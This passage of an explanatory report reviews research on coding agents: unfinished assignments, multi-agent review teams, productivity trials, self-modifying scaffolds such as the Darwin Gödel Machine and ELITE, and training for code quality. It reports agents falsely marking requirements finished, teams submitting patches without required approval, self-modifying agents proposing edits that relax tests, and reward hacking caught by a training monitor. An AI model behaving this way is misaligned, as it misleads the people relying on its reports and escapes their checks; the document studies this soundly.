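| Every requirement | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 82% | 1 of 10 |

The second row is modeled on an experiment in which Xuan gave two models the full requirements in advance. Test pass rates for GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving both rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed any more assignments. If the agents' failures had been spread at random, completions should have risen sharply. With ten independent requirements, an agent that meets each one 63% of the time completes 1% of its assignments, and an agent that meets each one 79% of the time completes 9%.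 Having the full requirements probably helped most on assignments that still had other faults.

This weakens the argument that agents mainly lack context. Giving them a company's documents and messages would save them some questions, but on this evidence they would still leave large jobs unfinished. A typical assignment may be too big for one engineer to finish in eight hours, so a skilled person might also have scored well below 100%.

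Xuan found that Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason, according to Cornelißen, is that Opus never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Opus also failed to meet requirements it knew, which accounted for 56% of the failed tests that could be matched to a requirement.

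The most harmful behavior for a real team would be false reports of success. Opus marked 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A colleague could easily pick up a project that is four-fifths done if the agent accurately listed what was missing. If nearly a third of the items marked finished are wrong, the colleague has to check all of them.

### The same pattern elsewhere

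Other tests of large assignments also show a wide gap between partial and complete work. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 product documents for established business software, each graded on an average of about 17 separate points. Most model-scaffold combinations scored between 52 and 78, but the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, delivered only 14.0% of the tasks in full. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a smaller gap on a benchmark from the payments company Stripe, where agents averaged 78.1% and passed every check in 29.4% of runs.

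Taking over a project halfway is also difficult. In *Take It From Here* (2026), six systems each had to continue 37 pieces of work. They fully delivered 11 of 222 (4.95%) when given each project's full history, and 6 of 222 (2.70%) when given a history filtered for relevant material. These successes are too few to show that the filtering did harm. GPT-6 Astra was the most successful, with four of the 37.

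A company might try to improve quality by having agents check one another's work. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns SWE-bench issues into jobs for four or five agents with different permissions. Only the implementer can edit the code, the code owner has to approve the changed files, and only the testing agent can submit the patch. Each agent also has notes that the others can't read.

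The best frontier team fixed 35.2% of the issues. Even when a team completed every required review and approval, its patch failed the hidden tests 63–81% of the time, depending on the model. In some scenarios, an agent whose approval the team needed couldn't read its own records. Teams responded in ways a software company wouldn't want. Claude Opus 5.5 teams waited for the approval until they ran out of turns, while GPT-6.1 Sol teams usually submitted the patch without it.

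The 35.2% isn't comparable with the 97% that a single agent scores on SWE-bench Verified. The teams worked with cut-down copies of the projects, typically four files and 116 lines, and many of their issues came from the parts of SWE-bench that OpenAI left out of Verified. The result is better evidence that a reviewing agent can approve another agent's broken code than that teams do worse than single agents.

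### Developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial is still the best-known experiment on whether AI makes experienced engineers faster. Sixteen open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them time, and they still believed it had after finishing the tasks.

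This result is now mostly of historical interest because the developers used models from early 2025. Their mistaken impression still matters, since many claims about AI and productivity rely on developers' own reports about their work.

METR reported the results of a follow-up in February 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up by a material amount, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the speedup reliably. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others took part but held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

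Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes five of them three times as fast to complete and makes no difference to the other five. With AI, all ten would take 6 hours 40 minutes, which is 1.5 times as fast. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, METR will see only the other five and find no speedup. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one it measured.

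Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If a developer starts three tasks together and finishes them all after three hours, each task appears to have taken three hours, even though that was the total time for all three. METR is looking for other methods, including automatic analysis of developers' sessions with agents.

Even a perfect trial of this type would measure only how quickly developers finish their tasks. A developer could save two hours today by writing code that adds five hours to a colleague's work next spring. The GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite counts releases as well as lines of code, but it doesn't show how hard the extra code was to maintain.

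### What happens to the code in use

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, a 2026 case study, describes one company that inherited a large AI-written program. An agent on the Replit platform wrote the first version, about 241,000 lines, and the company moved it into its own systems in July 2026. Many of its defects appeared only once it handled real data and a production workload, and faults that appear so late are hard to train models to avoid.

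The company kept the program and kept using agents, but with strict working habits. Each significant change starts with a short specification and a failing test, and ends with a test that guards against the same fault. The agent also keeps a record of past decisions and of explanations that turned out to be wrong, so that new sessions don't repeat mistakes. Over four months, five developers made 1,019 commits, at least 29% of them with an agent's help, and put 232 new versions into production. Nearly half the code is now tests.

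A team that releases almost two versions a day can still change its code, so having serious hidden faults in an AI-written program doesn't necessarily prevent further development. But this is one company, and nobody built the same product without AI for comparison, so we don't know how many defects people would have left or how much of the later work was repair.

Surveys cover more companies but are easier to slant. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes one in which respondents said agents had sped up coding but moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining the code. Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid for the survey. The finding fits Anthropic's experience that human review became a bottleneck, but METR's trial is a reason not to rely on developers' own estimates of where their time goes.

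Records of defects, reverted changes and deleted code avoid that problem, but they can be misread in other ways. Reviewers may spend longer on agents' changes because those changes are larger, not because they are worse. A line of code may survive for years because it works well or because developers are afraid to change it. Teams also give agents different work than they give people, often the routine fixes that are least likely to cause problems. A fair comparison has to match changes by project, size and purpose, then follow them for months. The study of infrastructure code did part of this matching when it compared merge rates.

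### What a well-run team might add

People who expect rapid progress can object that none of these benchmarks resembles a good engineering team. In SWE-CoWork, for example, a language model plays all 26 colleagues. Scores could be too low as a result, because a real colleague might notice an agent going wrong and step in without being asked. They could also be too high. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test, warns that its simulated colleagues may be more cooperative or patient than real people. An agent that fails to get answers from colleagues who are always available may do worse with busy ones.

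Better working methods help, though the measured gains are modest. Liu and colleagues used their diagnosis of agents' failures to improve a scaffold, and its average score rose from 59.4 to 63.0 with the same model. A scaffold could also address some of the failures in SWE-CoWork by reminding the agent of every unanswered question and by marking a requirement as finished only when a test for it passes. The tests would probably help more than the reminders, since agents that already had every requirement still didn't complete more assignments.

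Newer models are the strongest support for the objection. Claude Fable 5.2 already does about twice as well on freelance projects as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which lead on SWE-CoWork. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays in which priorities change and colleagues have to do part of the work. An agent gets credit only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Thirteen models completed fewer than 20% of the days, but Fable 5.2 completed 69.6%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't always produce low scores, and the best model can be far ahead of the average one.

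ORGWorld covers office work in general, and results on demanding software work are lower. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code from real companies, where agents have to get things like billing and tax right. Its best system, with the older Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, though the benchmark has only ten tasks. In *sudo L7* (2026), which imitates the work of very senior engineers, the strongest agents pass about half their attempts. More than half of its pass-or-fail criteria cover things other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent warned of a risk or overstated what it had done.

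## What agents that rewrite their own code have achieved

A scaffold is a program, so a coding agent can edit its own. Agents that edit their scaffolds have raised their scores on coding benchmarks, often by 10 to 30 percentage points, with no change to the base model. Much of the gain came from repairing very basic starting scaffolds, and it carries over unevenly to other models and tasks. The main results are also test scores, which are weak evidence of whether maintainers would accept the agents' code.

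### From proof to testing

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite was useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring statements inspired it. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its surroundings and a utility function, which scores future success. It then searches for a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now would yield higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, it switches to the new code, which can replace even the part that searches for proofs.

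This test is strict because a machine that leaves its code alone could still find a better rewrite later. To prove that switching now is better, the machine must show that it wouldn't do better by waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

However, the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Proving that even a new file viewer would improve a coding agent would require proving how a huge neural network will respond to the viewer on bugs nobody has reported yet.

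In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice, partly because a tool that helps one model may confuse another. Their agent instead tests each change by making it and then attempting benchmark tasks. Unlike a proof, this doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a change can score well by luck, suit only the benchmark, or make later improvements harder.

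Earlier systems also rewrote their own code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists Gödel Agent as the first self-modifying framework built on a language model. In SICA, another such system, the agent with the best benchmark results edits the code for the next round.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with one simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other can only view or replace whole files, so changing a single line with it means writing out the entire file again. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model. They did the same on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the exercises. Each round has five steps:

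1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the record of a task it failed and that task's hidden tests. It then describes one general improvement in the form of a GitHub issue.
3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest children attempt another 140.
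5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of picking a parent depends on its score and on how many working children it already has:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of children)

An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it. This gives agents with few children a chance to produce better ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage.

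The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run that took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. On the 50 Polyglot exercises that guided the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but the gain on the full set was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The agents found sensible changes, such as viewing selected lines of a file and replacing specific pieces of text. They also began to attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account and have a model choose the best result. None of this would surprise an engineer who builds scaffolds. The human-written SWE-agent, for example, already showed files 100 lines at a time.

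Zhang and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Usually the same, but always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

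Without the archive there was little or no progress, because one bad edit held back everything after it. When the unchanged starting agent made all the edits (fourth row), the score still rose by 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. So about 60% of the gain didn't require agents to get better at improving themselves.

The remaining 40% is evidence that the agents got better at rewriting their own code. In the full system, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. But the full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as that version, and a 10-point difference on Polyglot is only five exercises.

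The self-improvement was also only partial. The agents could rewrite their tools and working methods, but not the archive, the rule for picking parents or the tests, all of which people had designed.

### What later systems changed

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent with a better benchmark score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often not the case. Their system (HGM) rates an agent by the results of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks but each of its three children solves only 20, while agent B solves 25 and each of its three children solves 30. A's clade solves 45% of the tasks and B's solves 57.5%, so HGM would usually build on B.

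*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps HGM's search but gives the agent more evidence for each edit. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) can also show it the same agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. For example, if two failed tasks each depend on five parts of the scaffold but share only the search tool, and both failures have the same cause, comparing them narrows the possible causes from five parts to one.

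With a small Qwen model and equal numbers of test runs and edits, MGM raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%, while HGM raised it to 73.3%, so MGM solved three more tasks than HGM. The difference was much larger on Polyglot, where MGM raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2% and HGM raised it to 77.9%.

Running new agents on tasks accounts for most of the cost of these searches. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, reduce this cost by having a language model compare two agents' code and pick the one that looks better. Their system, SIFT, uses these judgements to estimate a strength θ for each agent, such that agent *i* beats agent *j* with probability θᵢ ÷ (θᵢ + θⱼ). It then uses the strengths and any test scores to choose which agents to build on and test next. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while running an agent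 on 50 Polyglot exercises costs about $6. On the full Polyglot set, SIFT's best agent with o3-mini scored 35.1%, compared with 29.8% without the language model's comparisons.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the search entirely in *Live-SWE-agent*. Their agent starts with only a command line and builds tools while it works on a task. After every step, it receives a short prompt to consider whether a new tool would help. In a library project, for example, it wrote a program to display catalogue records stored in a format that ordinary commands can't easily read. It also wrote an editing tool that warns when the text to be replaced is missing, because a standard command reports success even if it changed nothing.

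On SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent's extra instructions raised the scores of four models by 3 to 5 points over the same scaffold without them. Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with earlier systems on 60 of the tasks. It solved 65.0%, HGM 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. HGM solved only two more tasks than the DGM, but its search took 512 hours of computing, compared with 1,231 for the DGM's.

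### Improvement without a score

ELITE, the newest of these systems, decides which changes to keep without using task results (Ren, Rong and colleagues, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, November 2026). In each round, a model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, and the agent makes each one in a separate copy of itself. A program then rejects copies that don't run properly or that changed forbidden files. The agent reads the changes in the remaining copies, chooses the ones that fit together and rewrites them in a single new version. That version replaces the old one if it passes a stricter check that it works.

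In one round, the original command tool didn't report whether a command had failed, and it timed out when a command printed too much. One copy fixed the first problem and another fixed the second. The combined version fixed both, returning all 100,000 lines of a long output with the correct error code.

Ren and colleagues ran ELITE, the DGM and HGM three times each from the same starting agent, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the base model. The DGM and HGM used results on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. The researchers then tested all three systems on those 60 tasks and on 50 tasks each from Verified and Polyglot, which none of the systems had used. The table gives the average scores and the time and cost of each search.

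| System | Pro, 60 tasks | Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Search time | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The ranking on Pro is uncertain. For an agent that solves about 86% of 60 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is:

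√(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

On average, ELITE solved 51.3 of the 60 tasks, the DGM 52 and HGM 53, a spread of less than two tasks. Testing the systems on the same tasks removes some of the error from the comparison, but not enough to rank them reliably. If two agents got different results on only six tasks in a single run, the difference between their scores would still have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Each system's scores varied little from run to run, which shows that the results are repeatable on these tasks but not that the order would be the same on 60 others. The benchmark is also unreliable, since OpenAI judged roughly 30% of Pro's tasks to be broken.

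The DGM and HGM gained 27 and 28 points on the Pro tasks that guided their searches but almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, Verified and Polyglot, so most of their gains seem specific to Pro. ELITE gained 9 points on Verified and 5 on Polyglot. These gains amount to only about five tasks and three tasks, but ELITE beat the starting agent on both benchmarks in every run.

Ren and colleagues also tried a version of ELITE that tested the seven copies on Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. This version scored higher on Pro (91.7%) and lower on Verified and Polyglot (70.0% and 62.0%). This was a single run, but the result fits the same pattern, in which choosing agents by their scores on a few tasks favours changes that suit those tasks.

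### Picking the luckiest agent

Choosing the agent with the highest score can also reward luck. Suppose a search produces 30 agents that are no better than the original, and each has a 29% chance of solving any given task. If every attempt were independent, the best of the 30 would solve about 42% of a 50-task test by chance. Real scores would vary less, because some tasks are easy for all the agents and others are impossible, but the winner would still look better than it is.

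Fu and colleagues saw an apparent gain on Terminal-Bench disappear when they tested further. Their starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search, and the best-scoring new agent solved 19. When they ran both agents three times on all 89 tasks, the starting agent averaged 29.2% and the new one 28.1%.

The search had still produced a better agent, the one the judge rated highest. It had solved 18 of the 50 tasks and averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. The judge's review of the code had found that the top scorer's main new feature was off by default and that its new command tool was likely to fail. Reading the code can therefore reveal faults that a small test misses, although the judge was a stronger model than the one doing the tasks.

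Self-modifying agents can also raise their scores dishonestly, and researchers have had to block some proposed edits that would have relaxed the tests.

### How weak the starting scaffolds were

A scaffold that works badly leaves a lot of room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues put other base models into the DGM's starting and final scaffolds, with these results:

| Benchmark | Base model | Starting scaffold | Final scaffold |
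|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models, and on SWE-bench they clearly do. But in the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the scaffold was limiting the newer model. On Polyglot, the final scaffold added 16.5 points for o3-mini but only about one for the two Claude models. The search probably fixed a problem that affected o3-mini but not the Claude models.

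ELITE's first round followed a similar pattern. In one run, six of the seven copies raised the Pro score from 60.0% to between 76.7% and 83.3%, each with a different edit. The original must have had serious faults if almost any reasonable change could add about 17 points or more.

The gains also look smaller when compared with results from ordinary scaffolds. ELITE brought DeepSeek V4 Flash to 73.3% on 50 Verified tasks, but Chen and colleagues had measured 72.8% for the same model on the full benchmark without self-modification. Ren and colleagues also started ELITE from mini-SWE-agent, a human-written scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model, and the score on the 50 tasks rose from 70.0% to 78.0%. But Vals AI, which runs nearly every model in mini-SWE-agent, recorded 97.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 5 on the full benchmark. Ren and colleagues may have used harder tasks or tighter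 limits, but their result doesn't show that ELITE can improve on the best existing agents.

Repairing a weak scaffold is still useful. ELITE did the work in five hours for $8, and an engineer would take much longer. A company could run a similar search on its own code if its projects use unusual tools that no ready-made scaffold fits well.

Some gains do transfer to other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues tested a scaffold that MGM had developed on Polyglot, and the score rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a version of SWE-bench in several programming languages. HGM's scaffold scored 13.3% and 43.3% on the same two benchmarks, so how well gains transfer depends on the method. HGM did better in Wang and colleagues' own test, where an agent developed with GPT-5-mini and then run on GPT-5 matched the best officially checked human-built agents on another part of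 SWE-bench.

### Whether the gains level off

Progress slowed in the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, whereas it would have sped up if each improvement had made the next one easier to find. The first accepted version raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together raised it to 86.7%. Scores near 100% have less room to rise, but the failure rate shows the same slowdown. The first version cut failures by 54%, while the next four together cut the remaining failures by only 27%, and two of those four made the agent worse.

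The run with Claude Opus 5.5 was steadier. The Pro score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% with the first accepted version, 80.0% with the third and 83.3% with the sixth. The gains look gradual rather than like a sudden repair followed by a plateau, but this is one run, and each step was only a few tasks. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer DGM run would have kept improving.

The frozen base model limits what a better scaffold can achieve. A scaffold can give the model the right file, catch a failed command or allow a second attempt, but if the model lacks the knowledge to fix a kind of bug, the scaffold can only supply it by finding relevant text. Better scaffolds may also help less as models improve, since Dan and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered for two strong models. However, Live-SWE-agent's gains were about as large for Gemini 3 Pro as for the much weaker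 GPT-5-mini.

Research on scaffold loops can still speed up if a new, stronger base model does the editing, because it might find changes that the old one missed. Part of the improvement would then come from whatever produced the new model.

### What happened to code quality

The DGM, HGM and MGM all select agents by whether their patches pass tests, so a scaffold gains nothing by producing more readable code. ELITE does not select agents this way during its search, but Ren and colleagues still judged the final agents by their test scores. A rise from 60.0% to 85.6% could therefore leave the quality gap unchanged on the tasks the agent now solves.

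One of ELITE's changes probably did help with quality by having the agent review its own patch before submitting it. On a task from NodeBB, a program for running web forums, the agent used this step to remove three leftover database files with 15,710 lines of text, leaving its source code changes as they were. A maintainer would have objected to the files, but Ren and colleagues don't know whether removing them affected the test result.

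The quality of the agent's own code matters too, because every later version builds on it. Liu and colleagues warn that MGM's edits may not be correct, general or maintainable, and Zhang and colleagues say that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic too complex for people to follow. In SlopCodeBench, agents that extended their own programs usually made them messier, and a self-modifying agent does the same kind of work on itself. When Ren and colleagues turned off ELITE's checks for broken code, its agents ended up scoring lower than the starting agent on Verified (51.3% against 64.0%) and Polyglot (45.3% against 64.0%).

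A scaffold loop could optimize for quality directly if its score rewarded quality. Prompts are part of the scaffold, and short instructions have already made GPT-5.5's programs tidier and GPT-5.6 Sol's code more secure. A search through thousands of such instructions, graded by something like FrontierCode's rubrics, might find better ones. The search would need a large set of tasks to avoid selecting instructions that scored well by chance, and maintainers would have to check that the final agent's code had improved along with its score.

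Researchers could test whether existing systems have narrowed the gap by repeating METR's blind maintainer reviews on patches that the same base model wrote in the original scaffold and in the evolved one. If maintainers accepted the same share of test-passing patches from both, self-modification would have helped the agent solve more tasks but not write more acceptable code.

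## Whether systems can train on qualities no test checks

Training changes the model itself, so it could give an agent better habits in any scaffold. Models already improve by training on coding tasks they made themselves, as long as tests can grade the answers. Researchers have also tried rewarding readability and good design. This usually raises the score used in training, but there is much less evidence that people prefer the resulting code.

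### How tests change a model

A training loop for code usually uses reinforcement learning (RL). A grader gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO, a common version for coding, compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually rescaled by how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

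Suppose an online shop rounds discounted prices wrongly, and a model makes four attempts to fix it:

| Attempt | Tests | Reward | Advantage, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the shared rounding function | Pass | 1 | +0.5 |
| Copies the function into the checkout page and corrects the copy | Pass | 1 | +0.5 |
| Always rounds down | Fail | 0 | −0.5 |
| Changes the wrong page | Fail | 0 | −0.5 |

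Training makes the first two attempts more likely by the same amount. A reviewer would reject the second because it duplicates the rounding rule, and the next person to change the rule would have to find both copies.

If all four attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if one solution is far better designed than the others. A model therefore learns less from tests as it improves. When Cursor's Composer 2.5 model began to solve most of its training problems, the company selected and created harder ones during the run.

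A quality score could supply the missing signal. If all four attempts pass and the best-designed one earns a bonus of 0.2, its advantage is 0.15 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.05. But the bonus is then the only training signal on that task, so if it mistakenly goes to a worse design, the model is trained to favor that design.

### Models that make their own tasks

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game deciding who won. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, tried something similar for software, with tests in place of the rules. One model plays two roles:

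1. In the bug-making role, it explores a real codebase, works out how to run the tests and breaks something, usually by deleting code or undoing an old change. It also weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes some of the original tests fail and that every file it changed contributes to the failure.
3. In the repair role, the model gets the broken code and the tests that it had removed, which show what the code should do.
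4. A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if any fail. Some failed repairs become new, more tangled bugs.

The bug-making role gets the highest reward for bugs that are hard but possible to fix. If some but not all repair attempts succeed, the reward is 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share that succeeds. The reward is therefore 0.78 for a bug fixed in one attempt out of eight and 0.10 for one fixed in half of them. It is −0.8 if every attempt or no attempt fixes the bug, and −1 if the bug is invalid.

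Self-play raised the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model that had not yet been through RL by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout the run, the model scored higher than it did when trained on issues and tests from human developers. Continuing to train it to both create and repair bugs worked better than training it only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play. Simply rewarding valid bugs worked about as well as a reward finely tuned to difficulty.

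In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reimplemented self-play on a different model, starting from 101 issues, and got much less from it. Their own method adds a stronger "teacher" model, and the student model copies the teacher's successful repairs when all its own attempts fail.

| Training | Score on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with a teacher's solutions added | 29.9% |
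| SWE-growth, which also uses the teacher to choose tasks | 31.7% |
| The teacher itself | 38.5% |

The self-play gain of 1.4 points is about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. Liang and colleagues found a likely reason for the small gain when they examined 63 groups of four attempts. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and passed in three, so 79% of the groups gave the model nothing to learn from. The teacher, a better model, solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. Some of the improvement in SWE-growth therefore comes from a better model's knowledge, which would not be available to the best model in the world.

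The two results are compatible, because Wei and colleagues' model may have had more left to learn from RL. Companies are also using self-made tasks at a much larger scale. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, including some in which the agent rebuilds a deleted feature. To make such tasks more useful, *Socratic-SWE* (2026) bases them on the agent's earlier attempts.

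None of this rewards good design. When a model rebuilds a deleted function, a rambling version that passes the tests gets the same reward as a clean one. Since the original code still exists, a trainer could also reward similarity to it, but that would penalise good solutions that look different. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using tests as the main reward for fixing issues and adding similarity or learned preferences only as extra signals.

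### Passing without doing the work

Even a reward based on tests needs protection from reward hacking. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a model on software tasks with and without a monitor. The monitor read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. The researchers kept adding patterns to the monitor as the model found new shortcuts.

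| Average on three SWE-bench versions | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed honestly, according to the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a suspicious shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without a monitor would rank first on a leaderboard that counted only passes, although it had a third fewer honest passes than the model trained with one. The same monitor was used to measure honesty, so any shortcut it missed would count as honest. Still, the rise in honest passes is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that trainers can suppress the shortcuts they know how to recognise. Bad design is harder to suppress this way because it leaves no suspicious action in the record.

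### Automatic measures of quality

The quality reward that is easiest to compute comes from a static analyser, a program that scans code for known problems without running it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. When the researchers behind REAL, an earlier system, rewarded only analyser scores, their model learned to write empty programs and comments, which contain no faults. Trainers now usually combine the analyser with tests.

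Kadam rewarded two of Google's Gemma models for code that passed its tests and triggered no analyser warnings. For comparison, the untrained models wrote four solutions to each task, and a program chose one using visible tests and the analyser. Models trained with three methods, including RL, wrote code with 2.5 to 6.7 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than the solutions chosen this way. But people rated the RL-trained models' code only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

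The analyser's score improved, but people hardly noticed. The test could have missed a modest improvement, since only about 20 of the rated solutions came from the RL-trained models. The tasks were also mostly short programs, where design matters less than in a large project.

### Rubrics written by models

A rubric can cover things an analyser can't, such as whether a patch fixes the cause of a bug. Rubrics like FrontierCode's take maintainers too long to write for large-scale training, so researchers have tried having models write them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each repository and write a checklist for the fix. GPT-5 then used the checklist to choose among 16 patches from a weaker Qwen model.

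The chosen patches passed the hidden tests on 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 50.2% for the best alternative method. A perfect judge would have reached 65.6%.

A model could learn something new from a rubric when a patch passes the tests but scores badly on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubrics' objections to such patches as useful, for example because the patch had missed the root cause, and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise unhelpful. If a trainer used these rubrics as a reward, nearly half of the corrections beyond the tests could push the model in a pointless direction. The true share is uncertain because Raghavendra and colleagues relied on GPT-5's classifications and didn't ask maintainers.

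*Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, uses a rubric as an RL reward. The rubric gives only 15% of its weight to whether the patch is small and addresses the root cause, and 85% to how well the agent tested its own work. Scores for both rose during training, but they came from the same model that supplied the reward.

People did prefer the results of one Qwen Team experiment on web pages. A program clicked through four versions of each page in a browser, a model judged the recordings, and the researchers trained on the best version. The score on the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This shows that training on a model's judgments can improve something people value. But a visitor can like a page whose code is a mess, so the higher score is weak evidence of maintainability.

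### Learning from users and reviewers

A company can watch what people do with a model's code instead of asking a model what good code is. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In a test with live users, the trained version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

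The gains are small, but they come from real developers. Developers may have kept some of the edits only because they didn't look at them closely. Most feedback also arrives within an hour, too soon to show whether a design will cause trouble months later. The model also found ways to avoid bad rewards without improving its work, mainly by staying out of situations in which Cursor would penalise it. Jackson and colleagues noticed this and changed the reward.

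The Qwen Team used conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. It had a model label more than 500,000 exchanges by whether the engineer's next message showed approval or annoyance. After the opening requests, 20% of the messages were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied people tend to move on to the next request. Training a model towards responses the engineers liked and away from those they disliked raised its SWE-bench Verified score to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations. On a private company benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The engineers' reactions contained useful information, but the team measured the benefit mostly by solved tasks and didn't ask the engineers whether they preferred the new model's code.

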